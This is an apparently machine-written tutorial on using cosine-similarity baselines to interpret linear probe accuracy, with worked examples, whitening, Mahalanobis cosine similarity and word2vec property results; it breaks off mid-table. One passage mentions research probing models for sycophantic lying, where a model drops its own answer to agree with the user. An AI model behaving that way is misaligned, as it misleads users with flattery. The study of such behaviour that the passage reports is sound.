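# Cosine similarity as a baseline for interpreting probe accuracy

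## Embeddings, probes and the purpose of a similarity baseline

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network's internal vectors contain. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property of the inputs from their vectors, then tests it on new inputs. Many researchers take a high score as a sign that the vectors encode the property. A cosine similarity baseline tests the more modest explanation that the vectors for inputs with the property already lie close together for other reasons, so any method sensitive to closeness would have scored about as well.

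### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is the vector of numbers by which a model represents a word, a sentence or some other input. It usually has between a few hundred and several thousand dimensions, and nobody decides in advance what any of them stands for. Static embeddings, the older kind, give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText are the best-known families. In the skip-gram form of word2vec, a simple network learns the vectors by predicting the words around a given word, so words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. Because the vectors are fixed, *bed* has the same one in a sentence about a river as in a sentence about sleeping. This example comes from the dataset that *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced to test for this weakness.

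Contextual embeddings avoid the problem. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes a new vector for each word at every layer, based on the text in which the word appears. Researchers also call these vectors hidden states or activations.

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

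cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. In a toy two-dimensional space, *robin* might be (3, 4), *sparrow* (4, 3) and *hammer* (4, −3). Each vector has length 5. *Robin* and *sparrow* have the dot product 12 + 12 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. *Robin* and *hammer* have the dot product 12 − 12 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0. Doubling *robin* to (6, 8) changes neither similarity, because length cancels out. The formula includes every dimension, even though only some may be relevant to the question at hand.

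In many transformers, vectors tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Whether a value of 0.8 is unusually high therefore depends on the similarities of other pairs in the same model.

### Probes and held-out accuracy

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes a trained original model f that produces the vector f_l(x) at layer l for the input x. The probe g is a second, much smaller model that maps f_l(x) to a property z, such as a part of speech. Only g is trained on the labelled examples, so the embeddings stay frozen.

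Most probes are linear. In the general form given in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the probe multiplies the embedding h by a learned matrix W and adds a learned offset b. It then converts the result into probabilities to predict a category, or leaves it unchanged to predict a number. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes w · h + b, a weighted sum of the embedding's dimensions plus an offset, and predicts "yes" when the result exceeds zero. A still simpler version subtracts the mean vector of the negative examples from the mean vector of the positive ones, and scores each new item by its dot product with the resulting difference-of-means direction.

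A probe with several hundred weights and fewer training examples than that can fit almost any set of labels, so its accuracy on those examples means little. Researchers therefore test it on held-out items, which played no part in the training, and call a property linearly decodable if a linear probe can predict it on those items. If turns from one conversation appear in both the training and held-out sets, the probe can succeed by recognising the conversation. To prevent this, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) put all the turns from each conversation in the same set in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*.

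Researchers often report one of two other scores instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. For numerical properties, such as a city's latitude, they report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low, which nobody can answer without something to compare it with. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the consensus more strongly, holding that probe accuracy has meaning only relative to a declared control. The floor is the score that a declared simple baseline reaches, and the headroom is the range between the floor and the best attainable score. A probe at 88 over a floor of 50 and a probe at 88 over a floor of 86 are very different findings. Whatever the baseline,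 though, a probe shows only that information is present in the vectors, and Barez and colleagues stress that the model may not use it.

### The trouble with beaks

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to test whether word embeddings encode the property of having a beak. The positive examples include *robin*, *eagle*, *duck* and *penguin*, and the negative ones include *dog*, *hammer*, *carrot* and *bus*. The probe does almost perfectly on held-out words. But *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (Sommerauer and Fokkens, 2018) points out that most animals with a beak are birds, and the embeddings of birds lie close together because people write about birds in similar ways. A probe that had learned only to recognise birds would get the same score. Words such as *squid*, a sea creature with a beak, and *bat*, a flying animal without one, could separate the two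 explanations, but a test set drawn in the same way as the training set will contain hardly any of them.

A probe that only detects birds is good enough for sorting another list of much the same kind, but not for supporting a claim that the embeddings encode beaks or for relying on it with unfamiliar inputs.

The remedy is to test the same embeddings with a method that can use only how similar they are to one another. If this method does as well as the probe, the probe's score gives no reason to believe that the embeddings contain separate information about beaks. If the probe does clearly better, the embeddings probably contain something beyond general similarity. Sommerauer and Fokkens turn this comparison into a rule with three outcomes.

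The geometry of the embeddings is itself learned, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an accident separate from what the model has learned. *Robin* and *eagle* lie near each other because of the text used to train the embeddings. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes a static vector as a compressed record of which other words a word occurs with. *Robin* and *eagle* presumably both occur with *beak*, which may be part of the reason their vectors are close.

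When cosine similarity picks out the beaked animals, the embeddings contain information that predicts beaks. That information may be specific to beaks, or it may only reflect the overall similarity of birds, which also share feathers, nests, flight and song.

### Forms of the similarity baseline

Studies differ in how they turn cosine similarity into a prediction.

For the centroid baseline, the researcher averages the vectors of the known positive examples and measures each new item's cosine similarity to that average, the centroid. A cut-off then turns the similarities into labels. Sommerauer and Fokkens set the cut-off by rank, labelling the n words nearest to the centroid as having the property and all other words as lacking it. The centroid does not depend on negative examples. The method suits properties whose positive examples form a single cluster. If the positive examples are birds,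 turtles and squid, the centroid falls somewhere between the clusters and may lie near none of them.

The neighbour baseline works better when the examples are scattered. It uses the standard k-nearest neighbours (kNN) method, with cosine similarity as the measure of nearness. The researcher keeps every labelled example, finds the k examples nearest to the new item, and assigns the most common label among them. Sun and colleagues give closer neighbours more weight. With a small k, a few octopuses among the examples may be enough to label a squid correctly. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, take a related approach but group the examples by straight-line distance instead of angle. They merge examples with the same label into regions, as long as no region overlaps one with a different label, and then give each new item the label of the closest region.

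Some questions concern pairs of items, for instance whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The pairwise threshold baseline answers them with a single cut-off T, which *Lost in Context?* (2022) writes as an indicator function:

Label(t₁, t₂) = 1 if cos(t₁, t₂) > T, and 0 otherwise

The threshold T is the only parameter to fit. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados choose it by trying values in steps of 0.02 on development data, which are examples reserved for such choices. Because of anisotropy, a value of T that works for one model may be useless for another.

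The label-word baseline needs no examples. It scores *robin* by the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for *beak*. *Visualizing the Obvious* (2022) ranks properties for each noun in this way, with GloVe vectors. Barenholtz refines the idea for emotions by subtracting the mean vector of the other emotion words from the vector of one emotion word, which removes much of what the words have in common. Such scores measure association with a word, and a thing can be associated with beaks without having one, as is likely with worms.

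Training a linear probe means using the difference between positive and negative examples to decide how much each dimension should count, which none of these methods does.

### A weaker readout or a weaker input

A similarity baseline keeps the embeddings unchanged but uses a weaker readout, the rule that turns a vector into a prediction. Sun and colleagues follow this design when they run a linear probe and a cosine kNN on the same hidden states. Both methods use the same vectors, so if the probe is more accurate, the difference comes from how the information is arranged, not from extra information in the probe's input. The hidden states encode the property in a form that a weighted sum picks up but overall closeness does not.

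Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a formal basis for this. Classical information theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and by its measure an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text. Xu and colleagues instead fix a set V of prediction rules that the reader may use. The uncertainty that remains about a property Y, given a vector X, is then the lowest expected loss that rules in V can reach:

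H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f\[x\](y)]

Here f\[x\](y) is the probability that the rule f assigns to the true value y after seeing x. Usable information is the drop in uncertainty when the reader gains access to X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

It follows that if every rule in V also belongs to a larger set U, then H_V(Y | X) ≥ H_U(Y | X), meaning the best rule in V predicts no better than the best rule in U. When all vectors have length 1, the centroid baseline compares a weighted sum of a vector's components with a cut-off, using the centroid's components as the weights. A linear probe can use this same rule, so the best linear probe predicts at least as well as the baseline.

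"Best" here means the rule that a researcher would find with unlimited data. On a small training set, the probe may overfit and do worse than the baseline. The argument also doesn't cover the cosine kNN baseline, which isn't a linear rule. Its boundary can bend around separate clusters, and *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) argues for similarity-based tests partly because they can detect structure that a linear probe misses. A cosine kNN is weaker than a probe only in that it has no fitted weights on its dimensions.

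Another family of baselines uses the same readout with a less informative input. For a static-embedding baseline, researchers retrain the probe they used on a transformer's activations, this time on word2vec, GloVe or fastText vectors for the same items. Barenholtz does this while keeping the decoders, data splits and metrics of published studies unchanged. If an item is a sentence, the input is the unweighted average of its word vectors, which discards word order. A text baseline uses surface features of the text instead of embeddings. When a property amounts to a difference between two sets of items, *Excess Separability* requires the strongest classifier that can be built from their surface differences.

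Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call the general procedure baselined probing and write its result as a difference in performance:

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

φ(X) is the model's representation of the input and B the simpler one. The difference estimates how much more accessible the property is in φ(X) than in B, which is to say what the model adds. A cosine baseline on the transformer's own activations cannot supply that estimate, since the model's processing has already shaped every vector it uses.

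Comparing methods and comparing representations can lead to different conclusions. Suppose that a linear probe detects beaks in a transformer's activations, that cosine similarity on those activations does not, and that the same probe does equally well on GloVe vectors. The probe can then read a property that overall similarity does not reveal, but there is no sign that the transformer made the property easier to read. A study that compared the probe on transformer activations with cosine similarity on GloVe vectors would change both the method and the representation, so either could explain the gap in accuracy. The theory of usable information also separates these two choices. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives one definition that depends on the family of predictors, and a conditional version that measures what a representation offers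 beyond another variable.

Researchers often report two other controls, both of which Belinkov reviews. A random-label control, or control task, assigns arbitrary but consistent labels to the items to test how much the probe can memorise. A random-encoder control trains the probe on vectors from a copy of the model with random weights to test how well the probe can score without anything the model learned. A beak probe that recognises only birds could pass both, because arbitrary labels give it no cluster to use and an untrained network has not learned to place birds together.

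## Why a linear probe can beat cosine similarity on the same vectors

For vectors of length 1, the centroid baseline is a linear readout whose weights are the centroid, so a trained linear probe can beat it only by learning better weights.

The baseline is not quite linear when the vectors differ in length. It predicts "yes" when c · x > T‖c‖‖x‖, where c is the centroid and T is the cut-off, so c · x must be larger for a longer vector. Dividing every vector by its length before averaging makes the baseline linear and stops the longest vectors from dominating the centroid.

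### From the centroid to a fitted probe

Two standard methods lie between the centroid baseline and a freely fitted probe. Each method in this table uses more of the training data than the one above it.

| Readout | Weights | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive centroid | μ₊ | the mean of the positives |
| Difference of means | μ₊ − μ₋ | the mean of the negatives |
| Linear discriminant | Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) | the spread of items around their class means |
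| Logistic regression | fitted freely | the position of each individual item |

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean vectors of the positive and negative examples. The covariance matrix Σ gives how much each dimension varies, and how the dimensions vary together, among examples with the same label.

**Negatives.** The positive centroid contains whatever the positives have in common, including anything they share with the negatives. If all of a model's vectors have a large component in common, as anisotropy implies, that component may dominate the centroid. Subtracting the negative mean cancels it. The resulting rule is closely related to assigning each item to the nearer class mean, as Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, show by expanding the squared straight-line distance from an item x to a class mean c:

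−‖x − c‖² = −x · x + 2c · x − c · c

The term x · x is the same for every class, so it cannot affect the choice. Dropping it leaves a linear score with weights 2c and offset −c · c. With two classes, subtracting one score from the other gives the weights 2(μ₊ − μ₋), which point in the difference-of-means direction.

Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which items vary greatly for reasons unrelated to the label. The result is the linear discriminant, which R. A. Fisher published in 1936.

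Logistic regression can set its weights to whatever values make the correct training labels most probable. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove that logistic regression finds the same direction as the linear discriminant, given unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes. Freely chosen weights can therefore help, for example, when the two classes have differently shaped spreads.

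Each step also requires more data. In 4,096 dimensions, a mean has 4,096 numbers to estimate, but a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million. With a few dozen examples, the centroid may well beat the more elaborate methods. Snell and colleagues designed their networks for this situation, where a new class has as few as one or five examples. They found that straight-line distance to the class means worked substantially better than cosine similarity. Because they trained each network with the distance it would later use, the result may not carry over to frozen embeddings.

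### Worked example 1: a large but irrelevant direction

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, with positives at (3, 1) and (−3, 1) and negatives at (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The sign of the second coordinate gives the label. The first coordinate is larger in magnitude but unrelated to the label. If the items were sentences labelled as polite or rude, the first coordinate might be their topic.

Every vector has length √10. The cosine similarity between the positive (3, 1) and the negative (3, −1) is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Between the two positives, (3, 1) and (−3, 1), it is (−9 + 1)/10 = −0.8. By symmetry, every point's nearest neighbour has the opposite label, so a baseline that labels each point by its nearest neighbour among the other three gets all four wrong.

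The centroid of the positives is (0, 1), because averaging cancels the first coordinate. Both positives have a cosine similarity of 0.32 to it and both negatives have −0.32, so the centroid baseline separates the classes perfectly. On these four vectors, a linear probe is 100 percentage points more accurate than one cosine baseline and equally accurate to another. A study that reports only one of them could give a very misleading baseline for judging the probe.

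The centroid's success depends on a balanced sample. With three training positives at (3, 1) and one at (−3, 1), the centroid moves to (1.5, 1). Its cosine similarity is about 0.61 to the negative (3, −1) and about −0.61 to the positive (−3, 1), so it ranks the negative above the positive. This happens because most of the polite examples were about one topic, so the centroid detects both that topic and politeness.

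Whether including the negatives fixes this depends on their topic balance. If they have the same three-to-one imbalance, their mean is (1.5, −1) and the difference of means is (0, 2), which has no topic component. If they are evenly split, their mean is (0, −1) and the difference is (1.5, 2). The positive (−3, 1) then scores −2.5 and the negative (3, −1) scores 2.5, so the error remains.

The linear discriminant works in both cases. Within each class, the first coordinate varies widely and the second does not vary at all, so the discriminant puts nearly all its weight on the second. (Σ has no inverse when a coordinate does not vary within classes, and the usual fix is to add a small constant to its diagonal.) Logistic regression also separates the points perfectly, because the second coordinate alone is enough to distinguish the classes.

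### Worked example 2: overlapping classes and unequal noise

Real classes usually overlap, so suppose now each class is a Gaussian cloud with variance 9 in the first coordinate, variance 1 in the second and no correlation between them. The positive mean is 2 higher than the negative mean in each coordinate, so the mean difference δ is (2, 2).

The signal-to-noise ratio of a set of weights w is the gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

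SNR(w) = (w · δ) / √(wᵀΣw)

For Gaussian scores, AUC = Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give a short proof of this textbook formula. The two directions compare as follows:

- Difference of means, w = (2, 2): SNR = 8/√40 ≈ 1.26, so AUC ≈ 0.81.
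- Linear discriminant, w = (2/9, 2): SNR = √(4/9 + 4) ≈ 2.11, so AUC ≈ 0.93.

The second coordinate alone would give an accuracy of 0.92. The difference of means does worse than that because it gives the noisy first coordinate equal weight. The discriminant gives the first coordinate one ninth the weight of the second and reaches 0.93. Ying and colleagues also prove Fisher's result that no linear readout has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the discriminant, so no linear probe could do better than 0.93 here.

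A probe can gain even from a coordinate in which the classes do not differ. Suppose δ is (2, 0), both coordinates have variance 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means gives the second coordinate no weight and has an AUC of about 0.92. The discriminant's weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), and its AUC is about 0.99. Because the noise is correlated, the negative weight on the second coordinate cancels part of the noise in the first.

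*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) gives a toy regression in which the weights (1, −1) recover the signal by cancelling a distractor, even though they do not point in the signal's direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the difference of means the "pattern" and the probe's weights the "filter". The two point in the same direction when the noise is equally strong in every direction. As the noise becomes more correlated, the filter rotates away from the pattern and becomes more accurate, while the pattern stays fixed.

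A probe's weights therefore don't necessarily show where the property is stored, since some of them may only remove noise. Removing noise can also let a probe beat the difference of means on a property that does shift the class means, when other variation obscures the shift.

### How large the gap is in trained models

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2026) measures the gap between a centroid rule and a linear probe on frozen vectors from 36 models. The centroid rule assigns an item to the class whose centroid, scaled to length 1, has the largest dot product with it. This is the same as choosing the centroid with the highest cosine similarity, because the item's own length is the same for every class. The probe is a linear support vector machine, which seeks the widest margin between classes. Both were trained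 on 90% of the data and tested on the rest.

The trained readout beat the centroid rule by an average of 4.7 percentage points for vision models sorting images into 1,000 classes and 8.8 points for audio models. The gap was 6.3 points for language models that predict the next word, with 320 possible words, and 12.1 points for masked language models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. Avidan and colleagues do not settle why the masked models differ. The centroid rule was marginally ahead for two vision models trained on labelled images.

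These gaps are modest, but Avidan and colleagues first standardized every dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes any common offset and some of the differences in scale, both of which can hurt the centroid rule. The gaps would probably be larger on raw vectors.

Another of their experiments tested what caused the errors. On vectors from the vision model DINOv3, the centroid rule classified 85.5% of images correctly. The researchers then kept each class mean fixed and randomly rotated the deviations of the class's items from it. The amount of variation stayed the same, but accuracy rose to 100%, so the errors had come from variation along the directions of the centroids. Variation along the useful directions is also why the discriminant differs from the difference of means in the second worked example.

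The extra steps seem to matter less when probing for the truth of simple statements. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on activations of the LLaMA-2 language models and tested them on other sets of true and false statements. Difference-of-means probes were less accurate than logistic regression in the 7-billion-parameter model and about as accurate in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. These transfer tests did not use the covariance correction, which Marks and Tegmark apply only when the training and test items come from the same dataset. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracy for logistic regression and linear support vector machines, and reasonable results for the difference of means. Small multi-layer networks, though more flexible, did worse than the best linear probes.

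Marks and Tegmark also shifted activations along each probe's direction to see whether the model's answers changed. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model confidently treats false statements as true. With probes trained on statements about cities, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 for the logistic regression direction and 0.77 for the difference of means. In the largest model the scores were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.58. A direction that classifies well can have much less influence on the output than a simpler one.

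### Changing the coordinates changes the gap

The gap between a linear probe and a cosine baseline also depends on the coordinates in which the vectors happen to be written. Let M be any invertible matrix, and replace every vector x with Mx. If a probe with weights w separated the original vectors, the weights w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w, with the same offset, separate the new ones, because

w′ · (Mx) = wᵀM⁻¹Mx = w · x

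If an invertible matrix M transforms the vectors, adjusting a linear probe's weights to match keeps every item's score the same, so accuracy and AUC don't change. The same holds in reverse, so the best attainable linear probe is equally good in both sets of coordinates. The transformation loses no information, since M⁻¹ restores the original vectors.

Cosine similarity does change:

cos(Mx, My) = xᵀMᵀMy / (√(xᵀMᵀMx) √(yᵀMᵀMy))

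After a linear map M, the cosine similarity cos(Mx, My) equals cos(x, y) for every pair of vectors only if MᵀM is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning M only rotates or reflects vectors and scales them all by the same factor.

In the first worked example, multiplying the second coordinate by 10 turns the positives into (3, 10) and (−3, 10), and the negatives into (3, −10) and (−3, −10). The cosine similarity between the positives rises from −0.8 to about 0.83, and the similarity between (3, 10) and (3, −10) falls from 0.8 to about −0.83. The nearest neighbour now always has the right label, so the 100-point gap disappears. Dividing the second coordinate by 10 would restore the gap.

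The gap between probe accuracy and the cosine baseline therefore reflects how prominent a property is, in the model's own coordinates, compared with everything else that makes the vectors differ. It cannot measure how much information the vectors contain about the property. The property's prominence may still be worth knowing, particularly when another system will search or cluster the same vectors by cosine similarity.

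**Whitening** is a change of coordinates that makes the noise equally strong in every direction and removes its correlations. The matrix for it is M = Σ^(−1/2). In the second worked example, whitening means dividing the first coordinate by 3. The mean difference becomes (2/3, 2), both variances become 1, and the AUC of the difference of means rises from 0.81 to 0.93. In general,

(Σ^(−1/2)x) · (Σ^(−1/2)δ) = xᵀΣ⁻¹δ

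so the linear discriminant is simply the difference of means on whitened vectors.

Whitening does not require labels. For two classes of equal size, the covariance of all the items is Σ + ¼δδᵀ, where Σ is the within-class covariance and δ is the difference between the class means. Multiplying δ by the inverse of this matrix gives a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ. A researcher can therefore whiten the vectors with the overall covariance and run the difference-of-means baseline again. If the gap between the probe and the baseline closes, the probe's advantage came from allowing for the noise. Estimating the covariance requires many more items than dimensions, or some correction for having too few.

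Regularisation weakens the invariance. The proof applies to a probe that can use any weights, but most researchers add a penalty such as λ‖w‖² to discourage large weights and limit overfitting. If a coordinate shrinks by a factor of 10, the probe needs a weight 10 times as large to produce the same score, which makes that weight's penalty 100 times as large. A regularised probe therefore tends to be insensitive to properties in small-scale directions, much as cosine similarity is.

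A common way to regularise the linear discriminant is to replace Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. In the second worked example, the AUC falls from 0.93 with no regularisation to 0.87 at λ = 10 and 0.82 at λ = 100. As λ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means, as it also does for logistic regression with balanced classes. Close agreement between a heavily regularised probe and the difference of means is therefore expected and provides little evidence about the vectors.

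The choice of regularisation strength, λ, can also affect conclusions about a model. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained separate probes for several kinds of truthfulness and for sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. They report that chat training makes the sycophancy direction less similar to the others. In two Qwen models, the effect appeared only when they raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.

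### When training leaves the cosines undetermined

Training produces a model's coordinates but does not always fully determine them. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove this for matrix factorisation, a method used in many recommender systems, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* The model gives each user and item a vector, and the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will choose the item.

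Suppose a user has the vector (2, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products are 3 and 1, and the cosine similarity between the films is 0. If we multiply the second coordinate of every user by 3 and divide the second coordinate of every film by 3, the user becomes (2, 3) and the films become (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3). The dot products are still 3 and 1, so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine similarity between the films is now 0.8.

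In the notation of Steck and colleagues, the model approximates a table X of users and items by XABᵀ. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B the item vectors. For any invertible diagonal matrix D,

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ABᵀ

The regularisation determines whether training fixes D. A penalty on the product ABᵀ does not constrain D, because D does not appear in the product. If the model has as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly 0, while other choices give quite different values. Separate penalties on the user and item vectors determine the solution up to rotations, which do not affect cosines. Steck and colleagues consider it an open question whether the resulting similarities are the most meaningful.

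They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that the item similarities varied greatly with the choice of D. By the invariance argument, an unregularised linear probe on the item vectors would be equally accurate whichever D training produced.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem lies in the training objective rather than in cosine similarity. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the dimensions would generally break this constraint, so D can no longer be chosen freely. The proof overlooks the special case in which all the items have the same squared coordinates, as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) do. Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions. Bouhsine names the image-and-text model CLIP and the sentence-transformers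 family as models that normalise during training.

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues also recommend training with cosine similarity as one remedy. Their proof covers only linear models, although they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. The skip-gram word2vec loss allows the same rescaling, because it depends only on dot products between word vectors and a separate set of context vectors. In practice, the starting values and the optimiser determine the scale.

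### Cosine similarity between probes

Researchers also compare probes with one another by taking the cosine similarity between their weight vectors. A high value is supposed to mean that the probes detect the same thing. This use is separate from the baselines, but it has the same weakness.

Suppose two probes have the weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the second coordinate has a variance of only 0.0001, compared with 1 for the first. The probes give almost identical scores to every item because the second coordinate contributes very little, even though their weights point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −24/26, or about −0.92.

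Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) takes the variation into account. For weight vectors u and v it is

MCS(u, v) = uᵀSv / (√(uᵀSu) √(vᵀSv))

where S is the overall covariance of the test data. In the example it comes to 0.995. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same items, so it does not depend on the coordinates.

In the truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset, tested it on another, and compared its weights with those of a probe trained on the second dataset. Across pairs of datasets, MCS explained 98% of the variance in the transferred probe's AUC, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, whether the transferred probe's AUC was 0.99 or 0.60. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly in fewer than 100 directions, and the remaining directions dominated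 the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues introduce the proof in the follow-up paper and extend the test to three models and 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks. R² was between 0.93 and 0.99 for MCS in every condition, and between 0.06 and 0.72 for ordinary cosine similarity.

The proof assumes that the two classes are equally large, that a probe's scores within each class follow a normal distribution, and that the reference probe is the linear discriminant for the test data. Let s be the transferred probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the test data, and z the highest ratio that any linear probe could reach there. Then

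AUC = Φ(s/√2)

MCS = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

When z is large, MCS is close to s/√(4 + s²). Plotted against s, both AUC and MCS rise steeply around zero and flatten out towards the ends. Their shapes are so similar that AUC plotted against MCS is nearly a straight line, with a slope of about 0.56 in the middle.

The line bends or splits when the assumptions fail. R² drops to 0.79 if the reference probe is a difference of means, and to 0.83 if S is the covariance within classes instead of the overall covariance. In simulations, it drops to 0.84 with very unequal classes and to 0.67 when z is small. R² on the general language tasks fell from 0.94 to 0.002 when S included only each dimension's variance and left out the correlations between dimensions, so rescaling each dimension separately can't replace using the full covariance.

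Ying and colleagues report values of z above 20 for all their datasets, which would meet the requirement that z be large, but these values are probably too high. A z of 20 implies an AUC indistinguishable from 1, and the estimates come from training sets with far fewer items than dimensions, where some direction will always seem to separate the classes almost perfectly. The measured data fall on a straight line regardless of these estimates, but the explanation for that line is less secure than the reported values suggest. MCS also requires labelled examples from the second dataset to train the reference probe. Anyone with those examples could measure the transferred probe's AUC directly, so for now MCS is more useful for explaining why a probe transfers than for predicting whether it will.

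## Semantic properties in word2vec: the dangerous and the yellow

Sommerauer and Fokkens used the comparison between probes and cosine similarity to find out which properties word embeddings capture. They expected word2vec to capture properties that affect how things interact with the world, such as being dangerous or used in cooking, but not colours, which rarely make much difference to what a thing does and so leave little trace in text. Their results mostly fit these expectations, but much of the gap between probe and baseline probably came from how they built the baseline and chose the negative examples.

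### The word lists

The labels come from the CSLB norms, a dataset from the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain. It covers 638 concepts, mostly concrete nouns with a single main meaning. For each concept, 30 people listed properties, and the dataset includes those that at least two of them listed.

Norms like these are good evidence that a thing has a property but poor evidence that it lacks one, because people leave out the obvious. The participants described a falcon as a bird but not as an animal. Sommerauer (2022) continues the project in a doctoral thesis, *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*, and counts 36 birds in the norms. Twenty of them, including *duck* and *eagle*, lack the label "has two legs". Treating every unlisted property as absent would therefore produce at least 20 false negatives for that property alone.

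Sommerauer and Fokkens found verified negatives in two ways. One was logical inference. A food almost certainly has no wheels, so every food in the norms could serve as a negative example for "has wheels" once they had checked it by hand. This yields many negatives, but from only a few remote categories (for wheels, mostly food, animals and plants).

The other way was to ask crowd workers about words that one of the study's methods had wrongly labelled as positive in a first trial, and about close neighbours of the positive examples. For wheels, the words also included neighbours of *car*, *sledge* and *ship*. A word became a positive example if workers answered "yes" or "mostly" and a negative one if they answered "no". Words marked "possibly" were set aside. Three properties (dangerous, kills, found in seas) had enough of these judgements for a separate crowd-only list.

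### Probes, baseline and the outcome rule

The embeddings were the 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News. One probe was a logistic regression with default settings, and the other was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Because there were so few words, the probes were evaluated with leave-one-out testing, in which each word was tested in turn after training on all the others.

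The centroid baseline labels the n words nearest to the centroid as positive. The authors tried every n from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100 and reported the best result for each property. Choosing n by the test results favours the baseline slightly, but other parts of the design disadvantage it much more.

The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of true positives that the method finds):

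F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The outcome rule uses the F1 scores of both the baseline and logistic regression. This table adds a fourth row for a case that the rule leaves out. In the examples, the baseline's F1 comes first.

| Outcome | Conclusion about the embeddings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | None, since general similarity may explain both | has wheels, 0.90 and 0.96 |
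| Only the probe succeeds | They capture the property | dangerous, 0.58 and 0.88 |
| Neither succeeds | They do not capture it | yellow, 0.19 and 0.47 |
| The baseline wins | Not covered | is a weapon, 0.74 and 0.56 |

The weapon scores come from an exploratory run on the original norms, before the authors had verified any negatives. The network scored 0.63, higher than logistic regression but still below the baseline. The same happened with "is juicy", where the baseline scored 0.71 and the probes 0.48 and 0.56.

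With unlimited data, a linear probe on vectors of length 1 can always match the centroid rule, so these losses probably reflect the probes' training more than the vectors. Weapons are a small minority of the 638 concepts, and an untuned logistic regression trained on such imbalanced data tends to predict "no" too often. In the same run, it scored 0 for "is yellow", "is soft" and "made of glass" because it found no positive examples.

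This also makes the third outcome weaker evidence that the vectors lack a property. If a shortage of positive examples can make a probe perform worse than a centroid, it can also make both methods fail on a property that the vectors do contain.

### The results for nine properties

The next table gives the F1 scores on the full verified lists, using the better of two runs for the network. The "always yes" column gives the score for calling every word positive, calculated from the number of positives and negatives.

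| Property | Positives / negatives | Always yes | Neighbours | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| kills | 101 / 69 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| found in seas | 83 / 72 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
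| red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
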